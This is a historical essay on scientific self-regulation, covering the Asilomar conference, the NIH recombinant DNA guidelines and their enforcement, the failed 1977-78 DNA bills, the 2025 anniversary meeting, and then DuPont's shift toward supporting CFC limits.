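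Berg's laboratory made most of its sacrifice before the letter appeared. Mertz had the hybrid molecules and a method for putting DNA into *E. coli* in June 1972, nine months before Cohen and Boyer succeeded, and Yi argues that the laboratory's decision to hold back opened the way for them. By 1974 Berg was asking his competitors to accept a restriction he had already accepted himself. The restriction would have helped him by stopping them from doing the experiment he had given up, but he may also have thought the experiment was dangerous and found that stopping alone did no good.

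Berg gave up less than he could have known. Cohen points out that the Stanford group had inserted the SV40 DNA into a gene that its plasmid needed to copy itself, so the hybrid would probably have failed in *E. coli* anyway. Berg shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, partly for his work on recombinant DNA. Mertz gave up genetic engineering and, after her doctorate, moved to England to study tumor viruses by other means.

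## How the Asilomar conference turned a pause into funding conditions

When molecular biologists met at Asilomar on 24 February 1975, they had been putting off two types of recombinant DNA experiment for seven months, and many were losing patience. The organizers wanted rules for resuming the work, because without them careful laboratories would again risk falling behind careless ones. The participants agreed on a standard of care in three and a half days but hardly discussed how to enforce it. The NIH could enforce it because it funded most of the research.

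### Who came and what they left out

Paul Berg took suggestions from colleagues but chose the final guest list himself. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Journalists could attend if they filed no stories until the meeting was over. Some scientists came from companies such as General Electric and Merck. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) states that the organizers included them because they thought industry would create the greatest hazards by working on a larger scale.

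The organizers also invited Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, a member of the radical group Science for the People. He could not come, and they turned down the junior colleague he suggested instead. On the third morning the participants received an open letter in which the group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves and that the pause should continue until the public had more say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

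In his opening remarks, David Baltimore excluded the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique for weapons from the discussion. According to Yi, he thought the ethics and politics of human engineering could obscure the technical discussion. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement so quickly. It also meant that the people with the most to gain from the research had decided which of its dangers to discuss.

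### Three working groups and a panel of lawyers

Three groups of specialists drafted proposals. Richard Novick's group, which covered plasmids, sorted experiments into six classes, from those with insignificant hazards to those that nobody should yet attempt. Fredrickson describes the hostile reception. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that the scheme would become legislation. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics of gut infections, asked which members of the group had experience with germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. James Watson called for an end to the pause without such restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked him what had changed in the six months since he had supported the pause.

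Aaron Shatkin's group, which covered animal viruses, misunderstood the schedule and wrote its proposal the night before the meeting. All but one of its members thought most of the work could resume under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumor viruses of moderate risk. The exception was Andrew Lewis, who studied hybrids of the monkey virus SV40 and insisted that biologists should first develop safer organisms to carry the viral DNA. Donald Brown's group, which covered the DNA of animals and other higher organisms, worried most about "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist cuts up an organism's entire DNA and copies the fragments without knowing what genes they contain.

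Specialists in each area suspected that outsiders would restrict their work. Stanley Falkow, a member of the plasmid group, later complained that the harshest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. The final statement only partly supports him. It postponed experiments with toxin genes and highly dangerous microbes, but it required only the lightest precautions for combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature. Most work with animal viruses required much stricter precautions.

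Berg recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. Sydney Brenner also pressed for biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. Specialists in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, stayed up late that night to design a safer version. With biological containment, scientists could make their experiments more acceptable instead of just arguing that the danger was small.

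On Wednesday evening a panel of lawyers gave the scientists another reason to agree. Alexander Capron told them public bodies would insist on having a say. Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold them liable for accidents, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might even have final authority over their rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started. Fear of outside control is hard to detect in the 1974 letter, but it was now clearly one of their motives.

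The organizers spent that night drafting a statement and gave everyone a copy in the morning. Berg hoped to avoid formal ballots, but Brenner asked for a test of opinion on whether work should resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. The participants then argued about details until the lunch bell rang and Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. He, Watson and Lederberg were among the four or five people who voted against it. The organizers rewrote the text afterward, so the participants had approved its principles rather than its exact terms.

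### Matching precautions to hazards

The Asilomar Conference's summary statement set out four levels of containment. Each higher level added to the precautions below it.

| Estimated risk | Laboratory | Organisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary laboratory strains | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets | Existing strains, until safer ones are available | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
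| Moderate | Gloves, filters, air pressure kept low so that air flows inward | Strains with a clearly reduced ability to grow outside | Copying random fragments of mammal or bird DNA |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Strains that tests show can be confined to the laboratory | Making a virulent human germ resistant to a useful antibiotic |

The Asilomar statement called on scientists to put off some experiments, including work with genes for toxins and with DNA from highly dangerous germs. It also ruled out growing more than 10 liters of bacteria that could make harmful products.

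The NIH guidelines of 1976 made this scheme more detailed. They had four levels of laboratory, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. Using the rules in Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, one can work out what a biologist needed to copy a chicken gene in *E. coli*:

1. If the biologist began with fragments of all the chicken's DNA, this was a shotgun experiment. For birds, the guidelines required P3 and EK2.
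2. P3 meant safety cabinets and a laboratory with lower air pressure than the rest of the building. EK2 meant a weakened strain of *E. coli* in which, according to laboratory tests, the inserted DNA had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside special conditions.
3. If the biologist first purified the gene to 99 percent and had evidence that no harmful genes were present, one of the two requirements could drop by a level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.
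4. Once the biologist had copied the gene, studied it thoroughly and shown that it was harmless, P2 and EK1 were enough.

The same shotgun experiment with human or monkey DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so the biologist had to find one of the country's few P4 laboratories. The Asilomar statement would have allowed both this experiment and the one with chicken DNA at the moderate level. The NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* confirms that the Asilomar recommendations were less strict.

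### From a show of hands to a condition of grants

The organizers' draft included a section on monitoring compliance, but the participants never discussed it. The organizers left it out of the final statement and separately offered the National Academy of Sciences a possible model for monitoring. The scientists had therefore agreed on what careful work required without deciding what would happen to anyone who ignored those requirements.

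The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the next day, 28 February, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It took until December to agree on full guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director that year, then held a public hearing in February 1976, which some of the scientists resented. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists".

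The NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and published them officially in July. They applied from the day of their release to the agency's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, according to the NIH (1976). Applicants for grants had to estimate the hazards of their experiments and describe their precautions. Their universities had to set up committees that could inspect and certify the facilities. The panels of scientists who judged applications also reviewed the safety plans and could refer disagreements to the NIH.

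Fredrickson stressed that these were guidelines rather than regulations, and that they used "should" more often than "shall". But a biologist who ignored them could lose a grant, and the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* lists fear of losing funding, along with professional obligation, among the reasons scientists complied.

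Scientists in the field also had great influence over the rules. The advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists. It included David Hogness, who cloned fruit fly genes; Waclaw Szybalski, who had voted against the Asilomar statement; and Roy Curtiss, who warned that people might think researchers like him had a vested interest in the recommendations. The committee made the rules stricter than those the conference had approved, although one would expect regulatory capture in such an arrangement. Its members may have believed in caution, or they may have known that Congress and the public were watching.

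### Work that the grants did not reach

By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had applied the guidelines to their grantees. Companies that spent their own money were still free to ignore the guidelines. Congress considered bills to cover private work but passed none, though a few states and towns made the guidelines mandatory.

The NIH therefore had to rely on companies to comply voluntarily. In January 1980 it added a procedure that let them register experiments and ask for approval of safer organisms. Companies worried about their trade secrets, which the NIH had only a limited ability to protect. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that many companies submitted information anyway, but this does not show how other companies behaved.

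Stanford's patent application was another possible way to bind companies. In June 1976 Cohen told a meeting at MIT that the university intended to make industrial licensees follow the NIH guidelines. A license could then require a company to take the same precautions that a grant required of a university scientist. But Cohen was defending an unpopular patent at the time, and Yi finds little evidence that patenting controlled how people used the technique.

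### The insulin experiment at UCSF

The best-known breach happened in a university laboratory that the guidelines did cover. In early 1977, while several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, Axel Ullrich used a plasmid named pBR322 to copy rat insulin DNA in Howard Goodman's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He thought the plasmid was approved, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it, and the director had not yet done so.

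Ullrich's experiments ran from 16 January to 3 March. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but continued to study the bacteria and showed that some carried insulin sequences. The scientists eventually destroyed these bacteria and published a paper in *Science* that described the work with another plasmid, pMB9. Because they had finished that experiment only three weeks after the NIH certified pMB9, some people suspected that they had not done it as described.

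The university investigated the breach after rumors spread; no NIH inspection had caught it. A report to the NIH's recombinant DNA office is dated 20 January 1978, almost a year after the laboratory discovered its mistake. Yi does not mention any loss of a grant. Using an uncertified plasmid by mistake may have created little danger, but continuing after learning of the mistake was harder to excuse. The episode suggests that the chance of losing a grant was a weak deterrent when the prize was the insulin gene and nobody was checking the laboratory.

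It is difficult to say how common such breaches were, but two examples make it hard to believe that compliance was complete. An observer who spent three months in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at UCSF wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Under an earlier NIH arrangement, outside scientists could receive potentially hazardous viruses if they agreed in writing to take precautions, and a number of them broke that agreement.

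Boyer found a legal way around the strictest rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. To avoid needing one, he arranged in February 1977 for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura to build an artificial gene for Genentech, the company he had co-founded. The guidelines were much less demanding for the artificial gene because the scientists knew exactly what its DNA contained. Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978. Yi suggests that without Asilomar another group might have done so first.

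### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

The Asilomar statement had called for greater protection at first and for changes as scientists learned more. The 1976 guidelines promised frequent revision but contained no procedure for it. Within six months Fredrickson thought they clearly needed changing, yet they barely changed for two and a half years while officials held hearings and dealt with lawsuits and environmental reviews. Britain had chosen looser minimum rules that officials could develop case by case.

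Much of the argument for relaxation concerned *E. coli* K-12, the strain that most laboratories used. Singer's summary shows that reassuring evidence already existed in 1976. K-12 did not usually settle in the human bowel, though it could survive passing through. In at least one test, a person swallowed 100 billion lambda virus particles, and researchers found none in the feces. In tests that imitated natural conditions, researchers usually could not detect the transfer of certain useful plasmids to other bacteria.

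In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Anderson and William Smith had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the participants had little time to consider it. Fredrickson later regretted that the scientists who wrote the guidelines had not involved more infection experts, whose advice might have made the early rules milder.

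Biologists also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt many animal genes and that bacteria cannot remove when they read a gene. A bacterium carrying a natural animal gene was therefore less likely to make the animal's protein. This safeguard did not apply to artificial genes designed to work in bacteria, but scientists knew what those genes contained.

The NIH also supported direct tests of the danger. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin planned an experiment with the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumors. Opponents sued to stop it in May 1977, but a court refused the following March. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues put the viral DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. They published the results in 1979, too late to explain the first relaxation of the rules, but the NIH drew on its risk experiments in later revisions.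 The result was reassuring, but only about one virus in a weakened strain of one bacterium.

The NIH issued the revised guidelines on 22 December 1978. They lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. They also gave the public a larger role. The advisory committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public health or the environment, and each local safety committee had to include two people from outside the institution. The NIH then revised the rules about every three months, exempting more experiments and dropping many requirements for advance approval.

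### Did the rules protect anyone?

In 1983, Talbot noted that scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories over ten years and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Supporters of the rules could call this a success. But if the chance of a serious outbreak was 5 percent without the rules and 1 percent with them, the most likely result was no outbreak in either case, even though the rules would have been very valuable.

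The years after 1978 are more informative, because scientists did many of the same experiments with fewer precautions and still caused no known epidemic. This suggests that those experiments posed little danger from the start. It reveals much less about the most hazardous experiments, such as those with genes for powerful toxins, which the original rules banned and later rules still controlled more closely.

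The case that the rules improved safety is strongest for ordinary laboratory accidents. The rules required training in handling germs and discouraged pipetting by mouth, which could infect people whether or not the cultures contained recombinant DNA. Grace reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church both count better physical precautions among the most important results of Asilomar. Both were in a good position to judge, though neither gives infection counts from before and after the rules.

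The delays are easier to see. Scientists had to wait for safer strains and for space in scarce high-containment laboratories, and they needed NIH approval before changing a project. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, one of Boyer's competitors in the insulin race, had to use a P4 laboratory in Britain. Yet the field still moved quickly. Biologists cloned rat insulin within a year of the guidelines and produced human insulin the year after. Some delay was reasonable in 1975, when nobody could rule out a serious hazard. It was harder to justify after the Falmouth workshop, when the NIH took another 18 months to relax rules that its own director thought were out of date.

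## Biologists and the proposed DNA laws of 1977 and 1978

The scientists at Asilomar agreed on precautions for their own field with almost no outsiders present. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts complained that they were making public policy "in private" (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*). In 1975 he proposed a commission to study advances in biology. The Senate approved it in May 1976, but the House did not. The NIH issued its guidelines that June, and over the next two years Congress considered turning them into law, a step that many biologists asked for and then helped to defeat.

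### Cambridge and other local rules

In the summer of 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, campaigned to ban recombinant DNA research in the city, which is home to Harvard and MIT. Chira describes what followed in *Red Tape and DNA*. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended it by four months, and appointed a board of citizens with no stake in the research to study the question. After months of work, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, a position close to the scientists' own rules. The council agreed in February 1977 after a stormy meeting.

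The Cambridge moratorium lasted about seven months, as the 1974 pause had, but the pause had applied to everyone. Like a firm that takes precautions alone, Cambridge scientists were held back while their competitors kept working. In the spring of 1977 researchers at the University of California made a discovery that people in a Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued themselves. It was probably the copying of the rat insulin gene.

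Berkeley, Emeryville, Amherst, Waltham, Princeton and the states of Maryland and New York were also writing rules, according to Spivak and colleagues. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that New York's governor, Hugh Carey, vetoed a restrictive bill in the summer of 1977 after intense lobbying by biologists. Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, was one of the lobbyists. Fredrickson, the NIH director, called the "Balkanization" of the research one of the most serious threats of the period.

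The guidelines did not bind companies. In July 1976 Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits asked President Ford to extend them to all federal and private research. George Wald, a Harvard biologist, complained that some pioneers of the technique sat on the boards of companies that hoped to sell its products. Those companies also funded scientists' experiments.

### Asking Congress for one standard

Maxine Singer, who had helped organize Asilomar, changed her mind within two months about whether a federal law was needed. On 26 January, Singer (1977) told Representative Richard Ottinger that the guidelines gave enough protection and that federal legislation was not required. By 22 March she was writing to a colleague in Washington State that the guidelines should cover all work in the country, whoever paid for it, and that this would require a federal law. She also wanted the law to discourage states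 and cities from adopting separate rules.

A committee of federal agencies reached the same conclusion that month. Fredrickson (1977), in *Summary Statement*, told a Senate subcommittee that the committee's lawyers had studied four existing laws, including those on workplace safety and toxic substances, and found that no combination would clearly cover all the research. The committee wanted the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), the NIH's parent department, to license laboratories and register projects. Kennedy introduced a bill along these lines on 1 April. It would have overridden local rules unless HEW let a state or city keep one at least as strict as the federal rule.

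Kennedy soon began to rewrite the bill. On 8 April the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, wrote to Kennedy after hearing that the bill's override of local rules had been removed or drastically weakened. Lederberg (1977) argued that if every town reopened the debate, researchers would never know what they had to do to obey the law. He suggested that federal law should govern hazards to the whole nation, while towns could still act on dangers that especially affected their own residents.

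In their letters, Singer supported a law both to bind companies and to prevent a patchwork of local rules, while Lederberg gave only the second reason. Scientists like him backed a federal law defensively, because they feared a different set of restrictions in every city.

### The Senate and House bills

By the summer Congress was considering two main proposals. Kennedy's revised bill moved control from HEW to a new national commission. The House bill, sponsored by Paul Rogers of Florida, left it with HEW. Sullivan compared the two bills for the *New York Times* in *Legislating the Laboratories*.

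| | Kennedy's revised Senate bill | Rogers's House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who would make the rules | An 11-member commission appointed by the president | The Secretary of HEW, advised by a 17-member committee |
| Place of outsiders | Six of the 11 could never have worked professionally in biological research | Most of the 17 could not be engaged in DNA research, but some of these could be other biologists |
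| Licenses and inspections | The commission would license research and send inspectors | HEW would settle the details of licensing, and local safety committees could inspect |
| Largest fines | $10,000 a day | $50,000 |
| Stricter local rules | Allowed | Overridden unless HEW accepted that they were needed |

Both bills would have bound companies as well as universities, and both would have started from the safety standards in the NIH guidelines. They differed most over who could change those standards. Kennedy had explained his view when he introduced the original bill, in a speech that HEW's patent counsel sent to universities (Latker, in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*). He said the questions of benefit and hazard went beyond the laboratory, so the public had to help answer them.

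Latker pointed out a more commercial problem to the universities. Laboratories would have to register their plans with the government before starting work, and the law on public access to official documents did not reliably protect secrets that might be worth patenting.

### The campaign against Kennedy's bill

Scientific leaders began to take notice in February 1977, when the NIH invited them to read passages from the year's first bill, including its heavy penalties. According to Fredrickson, a bitter public forum at the National Academy of Sciences two weeks later ended their remaining indifference.

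That summer, 277 scientists at two Gordon Research Conferences signed protests against the proposed laws. One came from 137 specialists in nucleic acids, whose conference had raised the alarm in 1973. At the other meeting, 140 of the 164 biologists said that no one had found any sign of actual danger and called the rules an unprecedented "prior restraint" on research.

Harlyn Halvorson, a microbiologist at Brandeis University, united more than two dozen scientific societies behind a set of principles. They wanted HEW to have control, local safety committees to do most of the supervising, and researchers to hold a substantial share of the committee seats. The House bill met most of these demands. Halvorson objected that the Senate bill would create an expensive bureaucracy and give lay people too much authority.

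Some opponents compared the bill to Soviet policy under Stalin, when the Communist Party backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and persecuted geneticists who disagreed with him. Sullivan doubted the comparison because Congress was judging safety rather than scientific truth. He found that many researchers feared local politicians more than federal ones and had concluded that something like the House bill was the best they could hope for.

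Universities concentrated on pre-emption, the federal override of local rules. Harvard and two others formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist, Nan Nixon, and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened the override in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Harley Staggers, who chaired the full House committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill. Congressional staff found procedural mistakes in it, and Rogers produced his own version, which restored the strong override. A Harvard official told Chira that uniform rules would spare researchers red tape and let them choose a university without worrying about its city council.

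### Why Congress passed nothing

Supporters of a law could not agree on whether it should pre-empt stricter local rules. Universities would not accept a law without pre-emption, while environmental groups lobbied against it. Kennedy thought towns should be free to set stricter rules, but many influential senators did not support him. According to Xconomy, personal animosity between Staggers and Rogers also hurt the House bill. In September 1977 Kennedy put off action on his own bill.

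Zimmerman, who worked for Rogers's subcommittee, argued in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that the bills of 1977 had failed partly because they contained so much administrative detail, which attracted amendments and cost the bills momentum. He also blamed scientists who did not understand administrative law and saw any federal involvement as repression. Zimmerman had helped to prepare the bills, so he had a motive to blame their critics, but he was right that nobody in the debate had proposed replacing the NIH's safety standards with different ones.

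Supporters of a law got some help in November 1977, when Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned Herbert Boyer and his colleague William Rutter about the uncertified plasmid that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, had used in their insulin work. Stevenson warned them that if Congress passed a law, they would have brought it on their whole profession. Fredrickson left thinking he needed a mild law with pre-emption within six months, because he could no longer rely on scientists' good behavior.

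Early in 1978 Staggers and Rogers agreed on a simpler bill. It would have applied the guidelines to everyone for two years, set fines of $5,000, and created a commission to study the longer-term uses of gene splicing. Fredrickson called it "the most promising solution yet proposed". A House committee approved a version, but it went no further. By then Kennedy was losing interest. In May he and Stevenson asked HEW to use its existing power over communicable diseases, under section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, so that Congress would not need to legislate. HEW replied that this might exceed its authority.

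Meanwhile, the case for urgency was weakening. The Falmouth workshop had eased concerns about *E. coli*, the NIH was preparing to relax its rules, and Cambridge had let the research resume. Spivak and colleagues suggest that the promise of cheap human insulin may also have persuaded legislators not to regulate the field.

Without a statute, companies could choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines, and most decided to, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. University scientists could still lose their grants for breaking the guidelines, while company scientists working with private money had no grants to lose. In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission. The NIH penalized his existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years.

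### Britain's duty to notify

The British government avoided most of this fight because the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 already covered universities and companies, and ministers could issue regulations under it without asking Parliament for a new statute. From August 1978, anyone planning genetic manipulation had to notify the Health and Safety Executive and the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, a national committee that advised on precautions case by case.

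A duty to notify is much lighter than a federal license, but it had the force of law and applied to private laboratories, which the NIH could not reach. No British city was trying to write its own rules, so Britain had no equivalent dispute over pre-emption.

The British committee included trade union members who represented laboratory workers. *Molecular Politics* (Wright 1994), which compares Britain and the United States, identifies their presence as an important reason why the two countries' policies differed between 1976 and 1978. After that, worry about foreign competition overcame the unions' reservations, and the policies converged. The British rules became less strict even though a statute had extended them to companies.

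### Why the scientists changed sides

Paul Berg and Donald Fredrickson both thought that scientists had acted responsibly and others had then overreacted. Distillations reports that when an interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted raising the alarm, he said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do". Fredrickson called the beginnings "honorable" but said they had led to "dangerous overreaction and exploitation". On this account, the biologists turned against a law because they had learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

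Susan Wright is much less charitable. She treats biomedical research as an "affected industry" and calls her chapter on the bills "Derailing Legislation". In her view, Asilomar had set the pattern by defining the problem as a technical one that researchers should have a central role in solving. She also argues that much scientific uncertainty remained throughout these years, so the evidence alone cannot explain why the controls were relaxed. Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge citizens' board, similarly complained in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that scientists had reduced a broad question about the control of a new technology to a narrow one about laboratory safety.

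The timing favors Wright at first. Singer told Ottinger in January 1977 that no law was needed, and scientists were alarmed about the bills by March. The Falmouth workshop did not meet until June, so better evidence about *E. coli* cannot explain how the opposition began. Many of the objections also had little to do with the size of the hazard. Halvorson would have disliked a commission with a non-biologist majority just as much if the experiments had been dangerous.

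But the falling estimates of risk do help explain why the opposition hardened. In September 1977 Berg sent his colleague Daniel Nathans four versions of a public letter against the bills. Three of them, which differ only in their endings, survive together as *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)* (Berg, 1977). Most of their shared text is about evidence. It cites the experts' agreement on *E. coli*, the lack of any known harm after three years of experiments, and signs that similar combinations of genes could arise in nature. Berg was trying to persuade the public, but he was also conceding that his own warning had probably been unwarranted.

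Berg rejected the House bill as well as Kennedy's, so he objected to more than the lay majority. Yet in one of the endings he drafted, he proposed that HEW use section 361 to make everyone follow the NIH guidelines. He was apparently willing to see companies bound by law, provided that the rules were the ones scientists had helped to write. This position fits Wright's argument about control. It also has a practical defense, since the evidence was changing quickly and the NIH could revise guidelines more easily than Congress could amend a statute.

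Berg's later conduct was consistent with his drafts. In January 1979 he praised Senator Harrison Schmitt for opposing "oppressive legislation to control scientific research". According to LeRoy Walters's foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, by 1981 some of the Asilomar organizers supported abolishing the NIH committee they had asked for and making the remaining rules voluntary. They may have concluded that the rules had served their purpose, but they also had less need of them once there was no bill left to oppose.

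The lower estimates of risk explain why biologists wanted looser rules, but they don't explain well why so many cared who would write the rules. Krimsky's complaint about narrowness holds up whatever the scientists' motives were. Kennedy had suggested a study of the ethical, social and legal effects of the research, and the 1978 House bill included a study commission, but both ideas lapsed along with the bills.

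### The fiftieth anniversary

In 2025 scholars and scientists asked again whether Asilomar was a good model. In *Taking responsibility*, an essay in *Science*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is more an approach to self-regulation than any particular rule. People now cite the "near-mythic" meeting as proof that scientists can govern themselves, win the public's trust and still gain the benefits of a technology.

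About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the Spirit of Asilomar conference. The organizers deliberately invited many younger researchers and specialists from other fields. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told NPR that leaving the problem to experts was appropriate in 1975 because so few people did the work. He no longer believes researchers alone should decide, and pointed out that the tools are now cheap and widespread (Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025)).

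In the three months after the 2025 meeting, participants wrote and endorsed 27 separate "entreaties" rather than a common statement, and each entreaty needed the support of only a tenth of those attending (Rice University, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, 2025). This allowed more views to be heard, but it did not give a funding agency a single scheme like the one the NIH adopted the day after the first conference ended.

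Participants also discussed a recent failure of voluntary restraint. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, had left out the sequences of viruses that infect people. Within a month of its publication, a user had put them back and posted the altered model online. One critic who attended the meeting recalled a scientist there saying, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". The critic, who was writing for GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, thought the meeting had wasted a chance to strengthen self-regulation when the US government was unlikely to regulate.

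The events of the 1970s give only limited support to the idea that self-regulation earns trust. Walters believes that scientists increased public confidence by speaking up before anyone was hurt. But the Cambridge moratorium and most of the bills came after Asilomar, and some people were angry that scientists had decided so much by themselves. When HEW added lay members to the NIH committee in 1978, Fredrickson worried that they would not understand the science. The National Library of Medicine says he later supported the change because he saw that they had eased the political tension.

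## Why DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

DuPont fought limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for more than a decade, then came to support them as the evidence of harm grew. The biologists had moved the other way, asking for controls in 1974 and wanting fewer as the danger came to look smaller. DuPont said it had simply followed the science. Critics pointed out that by then it was earning little from CFCs and expected to sell their replacements.

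DuPont made two decisions that accounts of this change often merge. In September 1986 it backed an international limit, which it hoped would let it keep making about as much as before. In March 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs altogether. Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol in between, so the company faced quite different choices each time.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

A CFC molecule contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs do not burn or corrode metal, have very low toxicity, and evaporate at low temperatures, which makes them good refrigerants. Chemists at General Motors patented them for that purpose around 1928, and DuPont helped perfect the manufacturing and sold them as Freon. Other companies found uses for them in spray cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning.

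Because CFCs are so stable, they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would break down there and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces more ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine to react again. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

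CFCs also leave the atmosphere very slowly. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) gives lifetimes of about 55 years for CFC-11 and 140 years for CFC-12, the two most common kinds. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated that production would have to fall by 85 percent at once just to keep the amount in the air from rising, according to Stars and Stripes (1987). Suppose companies release 100 units a year and the atmosphere removes 15. If production were frozen, the total would keep growing by 85 units a year at first, and if production were halved, it would still grow by 35.

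### The 1975 pledge and the loss of the spray-can market

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of the American capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. It had begun asking about the effects of CFCs before Molina and Rowland published. In 1972 it invited other manufacturers to a meeting on the ecology of these chemicals, and 19 companies then set up a research program that eventually spent at least $20 million.

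After 1974 DuPont argued that Congress could safely wait two or three years for the results. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace leaflet, quotes the company's promise in a *New York Times* advertisement of 30 June 1975. DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. The advertisement did not define reputable evidence, so DuPont could decide for itself when the evidence was sufficient.

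Two weeks later, according to the leaflet, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, as calling the ozone theory "a load of rubbish". There is some reason to doubt the quote, because Greenpeace was attacking the company and the remark does not fit Maxwell and Briscoe's description of Shapiro as a lawyer who thought the industry harmed itself by fighting every environmental law. But DuPont was certainly campaigning against limits on CFCs. A spokesman estimated that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people.

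In 1975, before Congress had restricted CFCs, Johnson Wax announced that it would remove them from its spray cans. Other large brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and in 1978 federal agencies banned all but essential ones. Most European governments did not ban them, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept their spray-can business.

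The American producers now had more factories than they needed, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that the ban cost them an estimated 20 percent of the world market. For more than ten years they could not raise the price of CFCs faster than inflation. DuPont had learned how much a national rule could hurt it when foreign competitors did not have to follow it, so it had good reason to want any further rule to be international.

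### Why DuPont shelved the substitutes

Chemists knew roughly where to look for substitutes. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Chemists had known of such molecules for decades, but a company would have to make them cheaply, test them for toxicity and persuade customers to redesign their equipment.

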